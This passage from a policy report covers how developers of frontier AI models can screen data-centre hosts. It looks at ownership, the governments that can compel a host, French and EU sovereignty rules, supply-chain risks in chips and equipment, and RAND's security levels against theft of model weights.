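Even the list of officers may not have shown who ran the business. Khaleej Times cites media reports that one executive stopped being managing director in November 2023, but a joint statement by the US Commerce and Justice departments identifies the same person as chief executive in June 2025, according to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024 over suspected transfer*.

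On 23 November 2026 BIS added Megaspeed, Swiftdata and five other companies to the Entity List, citing a significant risk that they would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users. BIS will generally refuse licences to supply them, according to The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*.

One of the seven, MSFusion, would probably have passed a 50 percent test. A Cayman Islands holding company owns it, but it shares a director with Megaspeed, and a company secretary and registered address with one of Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiaries, according to corporate records cited in The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed*. MSFusion denies any "equity relationship" with Megaspeed, and if that is correct, no ownership threshold would have connected them. Shared officers and addresses do not prove control, since many unrelated companies use the same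 secretarial firm, but they give a screener a reason to ask more questions.

The allegations remain unproven. Megaspeed says that it takes American export controls seriously and has hired a US law firm to review its chips and compliance, according to *Speedmatrix Among Three Malaysian Firms Added To US Trade Blacklist*. The Chinese technology group Alibaba called the listing of its subsidiary Apex a mistake and denied that Apex had ever redirected restricted chips, according to Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens*. The American departments disclosed no charges when they confirmed their investigation in mid-November. A listing is not a finding of guilt, since BIS can list a company if it has "reasonable cause to believe" that the company poses a significant risk, according to a Federal Register notice.

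A listing can still make a host unusable long before any court rules. Malaysia's trade ministry said it would advise data-centre operators not to host the listed companies, lease them space or provide them services. A developer that depended on one of the listed companies would have had to find other machines at once.

### Whether ownership predicts conduct

Critics can fairly object that ownership is a poor guide to how a host will behave. A host with unobjectionable owners may still be careless, as a telecom supplier may. Owners can also rearrange their holdings to get below a threshold. SIA argues that broad American export controls have limited and diminishing effects and put American companies at a disadvantage, and expects the same of the Affiliates Rule. Its members sell the chips, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but checking thousands of names through layers of subsidiaries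 is a real cost.

As with Huawei, an audit cannot detect whether a host will later be compelled. Suppose Halden passes a thorough security audit in March. In June its bank blocks every candidate for chief executive except one, who replaces the head of security and gives a new contractor access to the servers. The audit was accurate but could not have revealed this risk. The developer could have found it in the loan agreement, which already gave the bank its veto.

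This reply is a good defence of looking for control, but a much weaker defence of fixed percentages. A state investor does not become dangerous when its stake reaches 50%, and a lender with no shares can be more dangerous than a shareholder with 30%. Percentages are useful to governments because exporters need a rule they can apply to thousands of customers, whereas a developer choosing a few hosts can read their contracts.

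An ownership check also cannot find every way a host could be compelled, such as by orders from the state where its site is located. There seems to be no public record of thefts from hosts that would let anyone compare different kinds of owners. A host that passes the check should therefore still have to meet every security requirement.

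## Which governments can compel a host, and rules that favour local hosts

A host may have to obey several governments besides the one where its servers are. The state where the host or its parent is headquartered can give orders to its managers, and a state where it does a lot of business can threaten that business. Raconteur's *EU restricts US cloud services plan* gives the example of a server in Frankfurt whose operator is headquartered in Seattle. German police can enter the building, but an American court can order the operator to copy files from the server remotely.

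An ownership check identifies some of the states that might have power over a host. The screener then has to ask whether each state could seize the host's machines, cut off its equipment, make it hand over data or order it to stop serving a customer.

### Orders to hand over data

The best-known American power comes from the CLOUD Act of 2018, which requires a provider of communications or computing services to produce data in its "possession, custody, or control" wherever the data are stored. Congress passed it while the Supreme Court was considering a case in which Microsoft argued that an American warrant did not reach emails it stored in Ireland. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French approval, though he said this had never happened.

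The Act serves criminal investigations, so an American official could not use it to obtain a copy of a European developer's model unless the weights might be evidence of a crime. Prosecutors normally need a judge's warrant to obtain the contents of a customer's files, and the Act doesn't oblige a provider to decrypt files for which it has no key. Intelligence agencies have separate powers to make American service providers help them secretly collect foreigners' communications.

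A European host can still be compelled by foreign governments. In 2024 Canadian police obtained an order requiring OVHcloud, a French cloud company with a Canadian subsidiary, to produce customer records from servers in France, Britain and Australia. OVHcloud objected that French law forbade it to comply outside official channels between the two governments, but in 2025 an Ontario court declined to cancel the order. The EU's e-Evidence Regulation, due to apply from August 2026, will similarly let a prosecutor in one member state order a company that offers services in the EU to produce data stored anywhere.

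Chinese law gives the state wider powers with fewer checks. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work, and the Data Security Law of 2021 requires them to cooperate when security agencies collect data. The 2021 law also forbids them to give data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval. A host in China might therefore have to give the state a copy of a model and then be forbidden to give evidence about it to a court in the developer's country without approval. China denies that it makes companies gather intelligence abroad, and lawyers disagree about how far the 2017 law applies to foreign subsidiaries. But a parent company in Beijing that receives an order can use its authority as owner to tell a foreign subsidiary to comply.

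### Seizure, shutdown and export bans

Only the state where the machines are can easily seize them. Police can take servers under a warrant, and many states can requisition property in an emergency. If the weights are encrypted on the drives and the keys are elsewhere, seizure stops the work without revealing the model. A government that takes over the site while the machines are running has a better chance of copying the model.

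A treaty can limit the local state's power. In 2017 Estonia and Luxembourg agreed to create a "data embassy", a part of a Luxembourg data centre where Estonia keeps copies of important state records. Luxembourg's authorities may not enter it without Estonia's permission. The treaty protects Estonia's own data, so a private developer could not rely on it. Two governments would have to negotiate a new agreement to give a company's weights similar protection.

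A government can also order a company to stop serving someone. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union sanctioned Nayara. Microsoft restored the services after Nayara went to court in Delhi. The suspension followed from the EU's decision even though the EU had no direct authority over services within India. Governments can also act through the developer, as the United States did with its directive to Anthropic in June 2026. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that users in allied countries lost access to the two models without warning or any remedy under their contracts.

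An export ban usually affects a host more slowly. The host keeps its existing machines but can't get new chips or spare parts, and may not get software updates either.

A government's legal power to compel a host does not show how likely it is to use that power. A screener should also ask whether an order needs court approval and whether the host may challenge it or tell the developer about it. A developer's contract can require the host to give notice of orders and contest weak ones, but it cannot override a law that requires secrecy.

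### France's ownership caps

ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, lists laws with cross-border reach among the threats to cloud hosts. It tries to exclude that threat through SecNumCloud, a qualification that cloud companies can apply for. French government policy directs ministries to use qualified services for their most sensitive data.

ANSSI's *Prestataires de services d'informatique en nuage (SecNumCloud)* (2022), which sets the current requirements, says that a cloud company must have its headquarters and main establishment in an EU member state. No shareholder based outside the EU may hold more than 24% of the company's capital or votes, directly or indirectly, and all such shareholders together may hold no more than 39%. Two American funds could therefore hold 19% each, but not 20% each. If the company is listed on a regulated market, ANSSI counts only stakes large enough that French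 law requires shareholders to declare them. This is easier to apply than the abandoned American test of 2025, which could have required a host to trace a $2 million holding.

ANSSI also bars these outside shareholders from having a veto or appointing most of the board. Halden Compute, the invented Norwegian host, would fail because Norway is not in the EU. If it moved to Paris, it would still fail because a Singapore fund owns 60% of it. It is less clear whether the ban on vetoes would cover Halden's Shanghai bank, which holds a veto but no shares.

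The host must store and process customers' data in the EU and administer the service from there. It may use a supplier from outside the EU only if that supplier has no technical means of obtaining the data, including logs and administrators' identities. If a supplier lacks the qualification, the host must also be able to keep the service running, either with its own skills or with help available from at least two other companies.

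These conditions allow a European company to run an American cloud. S3NS uses Google's cloud technology but describes itself as a French company entirely controlled by Thales, the French defence group. ANSSI's *Décision de qualification d'un service* (2025) qualified it in December 2025 for three years and attested that it offers protection from non-EU law. According to Thales' *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification*, S3NS can examine Google's source code. As with Huawei, someone must also check that this code matches the running software.

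### The Commission's levels and score

The European Commission also assesses whether a cloud service could keep running if a foreign supplier withdrew. Its *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025) does this by grading services against eight objectives. The Commission first used the framework in a tender worth up to €180 million over six years for cloud services for EU institutions.

Each objective receives a Sovereignty Effectiveness Assurance Level, from SEAL-0 to SEAL-4. At SEAL-0, companies from outside the EU control everything under foreign law. At SEAL-1, EU law formally applies but is hard to enforce. At SEAL-2, EU law is enforceable, but the service still depends heavily on foreign companies. At SEAL-3, those companies have only marginal control. SEAL-4 requires complete EU control with no critical foreign dependencies.

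A service's overall level is the lowest level it reaches on any objective. The European Commission also calculates a score out of 100. For each of the eight objectives, it divides the points earned by the points available and multiplies the result by the objective's weight, then adds up the results. The *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance* gives the level priority over the score. The tender required at least SEAL-2, and the score only helped to rank the bids that reached it.

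Suppose a French company licenses an American company's cloud software and runs it with its own staff in its own data centres. The levels in the table are estimates based on the Commission's guidance, and the shares of points are invented to show the calculation.

| Objective and weight | What the French company offers | Level | Share of points | Adds to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic, 15% | Independent management, but the American company decides how the software develops | SEAL-2 | 50% | 7.5 |
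| Legal, 10% | A separate European company, still exposed to American export controls | SEAL-2 | 60% | 6 |
| Data and AI, 10% | European AI services, with activity logged in the EU in real time | SEAL-3 | 80% | 8 |
| Operational, 15% | Local staff, who may need American experts for difficult faults | SEAL-2 | 60% | 9 |
| Supply chain, 20% | American software and chips, from suppliers the company can audit | SEAL-2 | 30% | 6 |
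| Technology, 15% | Mostly proprietary software that works with some other systems | SEAL-2 | 40% | 6 |
| Security, 10% | Strong certification and monitoring from within the EU | SEAL-3 | 90% | 9 |
| Environment, 5% | Published energy and recycling data | SEAL-2 | 60% | 3 |
| Overall | | SEAL-2 | | 54.5 |

Full marks for security and environment would raise the score to 57.5 but leave the overall level at SEAL-2. If the American company could instead log in and take control at any time, the operational objective might fall to SEAL-1, in which case the bid would fail whatever its score.

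The European Commission gave a real bid of this kind the same overall level. *Commission advances cloud sovereignty through strategic procurement* (2026) reports that the group led by the Belgian company Proximus, which uses S3NS, reached SEAL-2, while the other three winners, which mostly use their own technology, reached SEAL-3. ANSSI's attestation is compatible with the Commission's middling grade, because a French operator may be able to keep American officials from reading its data and still lose its software updates if the US government bans their export. At SEAL-2 the service can continue after such a ban, but it becomes steadily less safe without security patches.

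SEAL-3 provides less assurance for AI than its description suggests. The Commission describes services at this level as immune to disruption by foreign suppliers, but acknowledges in its guidance that SEAL-4 is unrealistic today because Europe depends on foreign chips and hardware. An AI host needs thousands of those chips, and the United States controls the export of the best ones. SEAL-3 also requires complete insulation from non-EU law. This may be difficult for any company with business abroad, as suggested by the Canadian order against OVHcloud, which belongs to one of the groups that reached SEAL-3. The Commission also relied heavily on bidders' own declarations and found that checking them took considerable effort.

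### From certification to the proposed Act

The EU tried earlier to include sovereignty requirements in a common security certificate for cloud services, known as EUCS. Drafts by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reserved the highest level for companies largely free of foreign ownership and foreign law, much as SecNumCloud does. France supported this, while the Netherlands and several other states feared losing access to American services. ENISA removed the requirements from its draft of March 2024, although Airbus, Orange and other European companies wanted to keep them.

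The Commission returned to the question in separate legislation, the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA), which it proposed on 3 June 2026. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), updated on 18 November, still describes it as a proposal, so no host has to comply with it yet.

CADA would create four levels for cloud services bought by public bodies, separate from the SEAL levels. According to Mondaq's *European Commission’s Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers*, level 1 would require storage and processing in the EU, and level 2 would also require providers to prove their independence from other countries and be transparent about software suppliers. Level 3 would require EU ownership and control, with citizenship criteria for staff, though the Commission could recognise some foreign providers. Level 4 would allow no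 foreign interference. The Commission estimates that 1% of public services need level 4. Lawmakers aim to adopt the Act in late 2027.

Some critics think the proposal goes too far, and others think it would change little. In *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*, Peters (2026) objects that it discriminates against foreign providers. Peters was writing for the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include large American technology companies. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, Irion (2026) expects the proposal to preserve the status quo. Details in Techzine's *EU cloud plans in CADA are ambitious, but spare the US* support Irion's view. Only 15 of 120 points in a tender would be meant purely to favour European suppliers, and public bodies could stay with an American cloud if the alternatives were disproportionately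 expensive.

Ownership conditions can also come from funding rules. The EU plans to help pay for AI gigafactories, which are very large computing centres for training and running models. Its digital funding programme already allows it, on security grounds, to restrict some funding calls to companies controlled from within the EU. An investor in a gigafactory therefore needs to check the terms of the call, whatever happens to CADA.

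### Whether the rules suit model weights

ANSSI and the Commission wrote their rules mainly to protect customers' data from foreign governments. A French hospital that sends patients' records to an AI model needs this protection. But the model's weights, on the same server, may belong to an American developer, whose main worry is that the French host, or someone who breaks into it, will copy them. A European host also can't shield an American model from American law, because the US government can give its orders to the developer.

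The rules fit better when the developer is the host's customer. The developer's weights then count as customer data, and ANSSI requires yearly outside audits, secure deletion when the contract ends, and a right to leave without penalty if the host loses its qualification. The European Commission's *Sovereign Cloud Framework explained* (2026) encourages private organisations to use the framework too. But ANSSI gives a host a month to report changes that could affect its independence from non-EU law, which is far too slow for weights that someone can copy in under an hour. A developer should ask for notice before a new owner takes over the host.

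The fit is worse if the host sells the model as part of its own service, because the American developer then becomes a foreign supplier. The developer would not be allowed the technical means to see what customers send to the model, which might also stop it from noticing when someone uses the model for cyber attacks. If the developer had no SecNumCloud qualification of its own, the host would have to be able to continue the service without the developer. A copy of the weights that the developer cannot switch off would meet this requirement, but few developers would agree to provide one for their newest model. More realistically, the host could keep other companies' models ready as substitutes.

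Neither scheme shows that a host could keep weights from a determined intelligence service. In a leaflet for cloud companies, ANSSI claims that SecNumCloud ensures services are robust against the most common cyber attacks. The Commission's guidance asks for EAL2 at SEAL-2 and EAL4 to EAL5 at SEAL-4. The EAL grades come from an international seven-step scale that measures how thoroughly evaluators have examined a product, not how strong an attacker it can resist. A developer may therefore reasonably refuse to give its best model to a host that passes every sovereignty test.

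### The argument over local hosts

The best argument for local hosts is that a country should not lose essential services because of a decision made elsewhere. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the most capable models are becoming part of national cyber defence, and that the countries producing them can withdraw access within days, even from allies. A local host answers to local courts and can keep running the software and models it already holds. Using local hosts also gives domestic companies experience they won't gain if every ministry rents from foreign providers.

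Opponents reply that favouring local hosts reduces security and capability. Large American clouds have had more money to spend on security and more practice at it. European providers' share of their own cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022, according to Techzine. Raconteur's *EU Cloud and AI Development Act* warns that a narrow definition of sovereignty could push public bodies towards providers that cannot support serious AI work. If developers then refuse to place their newest models with those providers, the country will have more legal control, but over weaker models.

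This objection is strongest for training. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of training a leading model grows two to three and a half times each year, and that two countries control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI. Few states can keep up, and a European training site would still need foreign chips. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend that most states aim to control inference at home rather than try to train frontier models themselves.

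A country would need far fewer chips to run a frontier model than to train one, even if it served many users. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI whose weights anyone can download, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would fill 2.8 terabytes, so holding one copy would take at least 35 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Serving many users would take more chips.

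Running a closed American model on domestic servers keeps users' questions in the country, but the developer has to trust the host, and the US government could still stop it from supplying the next version. An open-weight model like Kimi K3 avoids both problems because its weights are already public and nobody can recall a downloaded copy. But it is less capable. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a British and American government test in which models attacked a simulated company network. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. A government may also hesitate to rely on a model trained in China, even if it runs the model on its own machines.

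Most states would probably do best to use the best foreign models for ordinary work and keep an open-weight model running at home for services that must not stop. SecNumCloud or SEAL-3 would be a reasonable starting point for choosing the open-weight model's host, since the weights are public and the main dangers are interruption, tampering and foreign access to users' data. The state would have to obtain the chips and test the fallback in advance, because an order cutting off the foreign models could come with a ban on exporting the chips needed to replace them.

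## Screening the chips and equipment inside the data centre

Even a host with acceptable owners and a friendly government relies on other companies' equipment. A training cluster combines AI chips, servers, network switches, optical links and power units, and the host usually cannot see how their makers designed them. A hostile supplier could add a backdoor (a hidden way to get in), and a careless one could leave a flaw that any capable attacker can use. Governments mostly worry about hostile suppliers, although there is much more public evidence of carelessness.

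### What attackers and researchers have shown

The management controller, the processor used to run a server remotely, has the worst security record. It keeps running when the server is switched off, and security software on the server can't inspect it. In 2021 the Iranian security company Amnpardaz described malicious software that hid in the controllers of Hewlett Packard Enterprise servers and repeatedly wiped the servers' disks. In 2025 the American cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed that attackers were exploiting a flaw in widely used controller software from AMI, an American company. The flaw let them take control without a password. In a training cluster, an intruder with this access could stop the training run or load altered software onto the servers.

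Network equipment from American companies has also carried backdoors, and a check that excluded only Chinese suppliers would have approved the two companies described here. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed staff of the US National Security Agency opening parcels of Cisco equipment on their way to customers, fitting surveillance devices and resealing the boxes. In 2015 Juniper found that someone had inserted code into its firewall software that could let an attacker decrypt private traffic.

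The main risk from power equipment is a power interruption. Inverters, for example, convert the direct current from batteries or solar panels into the alternating current that buildings use, and switching one off could stop the machines that depend on it. Reuters reported in 2025 that someone in China had remotely disabled solar inverters in the United States the previous November, in an incident connected to a dispute between two suppliers.

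Nobody has publicly demonstrated a deliberate backdoor in a commercial AI chip. University of Michigan researchers showed in 2016 that a hardware backdoor is feasible by building a processor with a tiny extra circuit that could give an attacker full control and would probably escape ordinary tests. Bloomberg alleged in 2018 that Chinese agents had added spying chips to Supermicro's server boards, but Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied it, and nobody has publicly produced an altered board.

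Careless mistakes in AI chips and their software are easier to document. In 2025 the security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in the Nvidia software that isolates customers' programs from one another. The flaw could let one customer take over the whole server. University of Toronto researchers showed that one program could corrupt the memory of another running on the same Nvidia workstation chip. By changing one bit, they cut an image-recognition model's accuracy from about 80% to under 1%. Error correction, which data centres normally use, blocks that attack.

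### The American guidance on Ascend chips

BIS warned in May 2025 that anyone in the world who uses certain Chinese AI chips risks breaking American export law. Its *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) names Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D as examples. BIS presumes the same risk for any chip above the performance levels in its advanced-chip controls if the chip's designer or manufacturer, or the ultimate parent of either, is based in Macau or a D:5 country.

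BIS objects to how companies made these chips and does not claim that the chips spy on their users. The designers probably used American software, or the factories used equipment derived from American technology, so American export rules probably cover the chips. The designer would then have needed a licence to send its design files to the factory, and the factory would have needed one to send back the finished chips. BIS considers it very likely that someone failed to get a required licence. General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone to buy, store, use, finance or service an item if they know of such a violation.

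Before doing any of these things, a buyer is supposed to confirm with its supplier that both steps were authorised. BIS makes an exception for someone who obtains a chip solely to test what it can do, including by destroying it. A host could therefore take an Ascend chip apart in a laboratory, but it could not safely rent out Ascend chips.

Suppose Halden Compute, the invented Norwegian host, runs Nvidia chips for an American developer in one hall and Ascend 910Cs for a local customer in another. The developer never uses the Ascend chips, but Halden risks penalties that include losing its export privileges, which could cut off its supply of Nvidia chips. An American developer should therefore ask about all of a host's equipment, not only the machines it will rent.

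China's commerce ministry responded that anyone who carried out the American measure or helped to do so might be breaking China's law against foreign sanctions. A host with business in both countries could face penalties whichever government it obeyed.

### The Commerce programme and the FCC

The Commerce Department has a broader power over equipment used within the United States. Under its Information and Communications Technology and Services (ICTS) programme, which implements a presidential order of May 2019, it can ban or set conditions on transactions in technology from companies that a foreign adversary owns, controls or can direct. The department published the programme's final rule in December 2024, and it took effect on 4 February 2025 (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2024).

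The department has used this power against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky and against Chinese and Russian technology in connected cars, but not yet against data-centre equipment. In autumn 2024 it said it intended to regulate products and services for cloud computing and data centres. Law360's *How FCC Covered List Blitz Is Sidelining Commerce Dept* (2026) reports that the office responsible had imposed no new restrictions of any kind under the second Trump administration by August 2026. Five Republican committee chairs had asked the office in October 2025 to investigate foreign adversaries' equipment for AI data centres, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Import Restrictions Sought on More Chinese Goods*.

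The FCC has acted instead, although its powers are narrower. Devices that emit radio-frequency energy need its authorisation before companies can sell them in the United States, and these include fast digital electronics, which emit some as a side effect. Since 13 October 2026, the FCC has refused to authorise a device containing "logic-bearing" components from a company on its Covered List if it would have refused the same device made by that company. Quinn points out in *China, the FCC, and the Logic of Transceivers* that this rule does not affect the largest Chinese makers of optical equipment for data centres, because they are not on the list.

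The FCC now also lists whole product categories based on where the products are made. In July 2026 it added foreign-made power inverters, whatever the maker's nationality, according to Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026). Arnold & Porter's *FCC's Next Move on Supply Chain Security* (2026) explains that the listing now covers only inverters that work with the grid and can communicate remotely or accept a part that lets them do so. An operator that wants to sell power from a data centre's batteries back to the grid would have to check a new German-made inverter as well as a Chinese-made one.

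The FCC may next restrict optical transceivers, the small modules that turn electrical signals into light and back so that data can travel between machines over optical fibre. Reuters reported in August 2026 that the FCC was drafting a ban on imports of new Chinese models, to stop Chinese companies from stealing data, installing malicious software or disrupting data centres. Three of Reuters' sources said the FCC would ban new models from all foreign producers and then exempt many that are not Chinese (Business Standard, *US drafting ban on Chinese data centre networking devices, says report*). The FCC had announced no such listing by September.

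FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats in Domestic Telecommunications Service* (2026), a proposal from April, also seeks public comment on whether to forbid American telecom carriers to connect with any data centre that a Covered List company owns or operates. A data centre without those connections would be almost useless as a commercial host. The FCC's reasons come from earlier cases against Chinese carriers. It found, for example, that China Telecom's network had misrouted large amounts of American traffic, often for months at a time and sometimes including government traffic.

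The FCC was still considering limits on Chinese carriers' data centres in late November, according to Tiền Phong's *Mâu thuẫn Mỹ*. After a related vote that month on access to American telephone numbers, China's commerce ministry accused the FCC of abusing its authority and exaggerating security risks without a factual basis.

### China's questions to Nvidia

China makes similar accusations about American chips. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in its H20, a chip designed to stay within American export limits. The regulator noted that American lawmakers wanted advanced chips to report their location. It also said that unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. It asked Nvidia for documents but published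 no evidence of a backdoor.

Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors that would let anyone reach or control them remotely. A few days later, its chief security officer, David Reber, added that the chips also had no kill switches or spyware, and should not have them. He argued that a built-in switch would be a permanent weakness that hackers could find and use. He contrasted it with software for finding or erasing a lost phone, which the owner chooses to use and can turn off.

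Reber's argument is a good reason not to build a kill switch, but it can't prove to a Chinese buyer that none exists. The buyer would need the chip's design and a way to confirm that the factory had followed it. Britain struggled with the equivalent check on Huawei's software. An American buyer of Ascend chips would have the same difficulty.

Reuters reported in November 2025 that Chinese officials had told new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Sites less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, while officials would decide case by case on projects further along. The government did not publish this guidance, and Reuters could not establish whether it applied nationwide.

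Both governments therefore screen each other's chips, but for different stated reasons. China suspects that American chips could send out data about their users or be shut down on command. The United States objects to Ascend chips because their makers probably broke export law. Its claims about spying and sabotage concern only network and power equipment. Both governments also have a commercial reason to favour their own manufacturers. The security concerns may still be valid, but a buyer shouldn't treat either government's ban as a finding that a particular chip contains a backdoor.

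### The proposed European rules

In January 2026, the European Commission proposed a revision of the Cybersecurity Act that would let the EU restrict high-risk suppliers in many industries beyond telecoms. EU legislators were still considering it in July. The revision could apply to AI hosts because it covers the critical sectors in the EU's existing cybersecurity directive, which include cloud companies and data centres.

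Under the proposal, the Commission or a group of member states could start a joint assessment of the risks in a supply chain. The Commission could then designate a country as a cybersecurity concern. It would consider, among other things, whether that country's laws make companies report software flaws to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them, and whether independent courts can restrain the state. Suppliers based in or controlled from a designated country could go on a list of high-risk suppliers.

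The Commission would also have to identify which equipment in a sector was important enough to protect before it could require companies to use several suppliers, submit to audits or, in the strictest case, stop using high-risk suppliers' components in that equipment. The proposal already identifies this equipment for mobile networks and sets the three-year deadline for removing those components. It sets no deadline for AI chips or servers, so a European host would not have to remove any of them when the Act took effect.

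The proposal names no country. In principle the Commission could designate the United States, but this is hard to imagine because Europe depends so heavily on American chips. Huawei objects that excluding suppliers by country of origin, without evidence about their products, breaks the EU's principles of fairness and proportionality. The Commission could reply with Britain's argument that a government could compel a supplier to act on its behalf. That argument is stronger for equipment that receives regular updates than for a power cable.

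### How a buyer checks components

A host should begin with an inventory of every component that can run software or cut the power. The inventory should record each component's maker, factory, model and firmware version, where firmware is the built-in software that starts and controls a device. Recording only the server's brand would miss some suppliers, because the management controller may come from one company and its software from another. According to Pillsbury, the FCC is asking whether to require detailed parts lists. From December 2027, US law will bar federal agencies from buying certain products that contain chips from the Chinese manufacturers SMIC, YMTC and CXMT, so the agencies' suppliers will need to know what is on each circuit board.

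The contract should then bind the supplier's own suppliers. A server maker that runs short of network cards in the third month of a delivery might buy some from a factory the host has never heard of. The host would have approved the first batch but would know little about the second. The host therefore needs a term that forbids substitutions without its consent, and the server maker needs the same term in its contracts with subcontractors. Other useful terms require suppliers to report flaws quickly, keep manufacturing records and allow inspections. The draft SL5 standard contains stricter supplier controls.

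Equipment from an honest maker can still be tampered with in transit, as the intercepted Cisco parcels were. To guard against this, the factory can record serial numbers, photograph the boards, fit tamper-evident seals, and hand the shipment only to named carriers. Staff at the data centre then check everything against the factory's records on arrival. Seals can't stop an agency that knows how to replace them. Cisco responded to the interceptions by sending some equipment to addresses unconnected with the real customer, but an order for 10,000 servers is hard to disguise. The same checks should cover spare parts and machines returning from repair.

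Testing a sample is a good way to find widespread tampering but will probably miss a targeted attack. Suppose a host receives 10,000 servers and inspects 300 at random. If someone has altered 100 of them, the host has about a 95% chance of inspecting at least one. If someone has altered only one, the chance is 3%, and one may be enough to let an intruder into the network. These figures assume that the inspectors would recognise the alteration, which is doubtful for a circuit inside a chip.

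The choice of testing laboratory also matters. FCC chair Brendan Carr argues that laboratories see confidential information about products, often months before release, and could steal it or approve insecure equipment. In October 2026, the FCC voted to bar Chinese laboratories from testing electronics for the American market, starting in December 2028. Carr said that 82% of these electronics were tested in China in 2025 and only about 4% in the United States, according to The Korea Times' *FCC votes to ban all Chinese labs from testing US electronics* (2026).

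Firmware is the only thing a host can check on every machine. The maker signs each version with a secret key, and the device will not start a version without a valid signature. The host also calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the firmware changes, and compares it with the value the maker published. A separate security chip should calculate the hash, since a compromised controller could falsely report the expected value. The host has to repeat the check after every update and repair.

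A matching hash shows that the firmware is what the maker released, but not that the maker is honest or competent. The flawed AMI software would have passed this check. For important components, a host therefore also needs an independent review of the code, or at least a supplier that fixes flaws quickly.

### When there is no substitute

Excluding a supplier is practical only if someone else can make the part. Innolight, a Chinese company, has 27% of the world market for data-centre transceivers, according to Business Standard, and Counterpoint Research's *Innolight, Coherent, Lumentum* (2026) estimates that Chinese manufacturers together supply about two-thirds of all units. To replace them worldwide, the remaining makers would have to triple their output. An American ban would require a smaller increase, but Counterpoint still expects shortages and higher costs. The Chinese transceivers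 also use American processing chips and lasers, so a ban would hurt American suppliers.

Cignal AI's *FCC Ban on New Chinese Optical Modules* (2026) argues that there is no real security reason to accept these costs, because a transceiver cannot store or analyse the data passing through it, is managed by the non-Chinese equipment it plugs into, and often carries data that large cloud companies have encrypted. This is a good argument against the fear of theft where the link is encrypted, but a weaker one against the fear of disruption. Encryption does not stop a module from failing on command, and a training run can stall if enough links fail together. Buying from two suppliers and keeping spares would reduce that risk at a lower cost than a ban.

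The choice of AI chips is narrower still. Nvidia dominates the market, with AMD a distant second. Google and Amazon design their own chips, but a host cannot simply buy them in quantity. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes most of the leading designs, so a developer that uses several brands may still depend on the same factories. Developers also tune their software to a particular chip, which makes it hard to change supplier during a training run. China has chosen to exclude foreign chips from some sites anyway, even though this means using less capable hardware.

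Most developers will not give up chips they cannot replace without evidence of a backdoor. They can still be strict about management controllers, switches and power equipment, which are usually available from other suppliers. For the chips, they have to assume that a flaw may exist and make it hard to exploit. A chip that secretly copied a model's weights would still need a way to send them out of the building, and the host controls the network it could use.

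## Setting a security level and auditing a host against it

No data centre is secure against every attacker. A locked server room will keep out a burglar but not a foreign intelligence service that has recruited one of the electricians. Before a developer audits a host, it has to decide which attackers the host must be able to stop, because an auditor can only check a site against a stated requirement. This decision depends on which model the host will hold.

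### RAND's five security levels

The most widely cited scale comes from RAND (2024), an American research organisation. RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights. These include bribery, armed break-ins, tricking an employee into giving away a password, and picking up the faint signals that computers give off. Attackers have already used most of the 38 against real systems.

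RAND also described five grades of attacker by the people, time and money behind a single operation, from one person with a few days and up to $1,000 to a thousand specialists with years and up to $1 billion. Experts then scored, from 1 to 5, how likely each grade was to succeed with each method against an ordinary technology company. Defences against a method start at the security level meant to stop the weakest grade that scored above 1 for that method. Eight of the 38 methods scored 1 for the three weakest grades but higher for states, so a host that expects only criminals doesn't need to defend against those eight.

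| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Budget for one operation | What it adds at the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 | An ordinary cloud data centre with access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort or attacking at random | Up to $10,000 | Guards, visitor records, encrypted transfers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Up to $1 million | Sweeps for intruders and hidden devices, dedicated machines for weights, a programme to detect disloyal staff |
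| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | Up to $10 million | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing where available, vetting of investors |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network for stored weights, supervision of everyone who enters, equipment only from extremely reliable sources |

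Each level includes the measures from the levels below it. RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, so that an attacker who defeats one layer still faces others. RAND wrote the levels for developers, so applying them to a separate host takes some interpretation. For example, limiting which employees can copy the weights is mainly the developer's job, while searching the building for hidden devices is the host's.

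The levels are informed estimates. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but differed sharply about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, and others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND judged SL5 unachievable in 2024. The scores also describe a single operation. A state-backed group with a 5% chance of success per attempt has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts.

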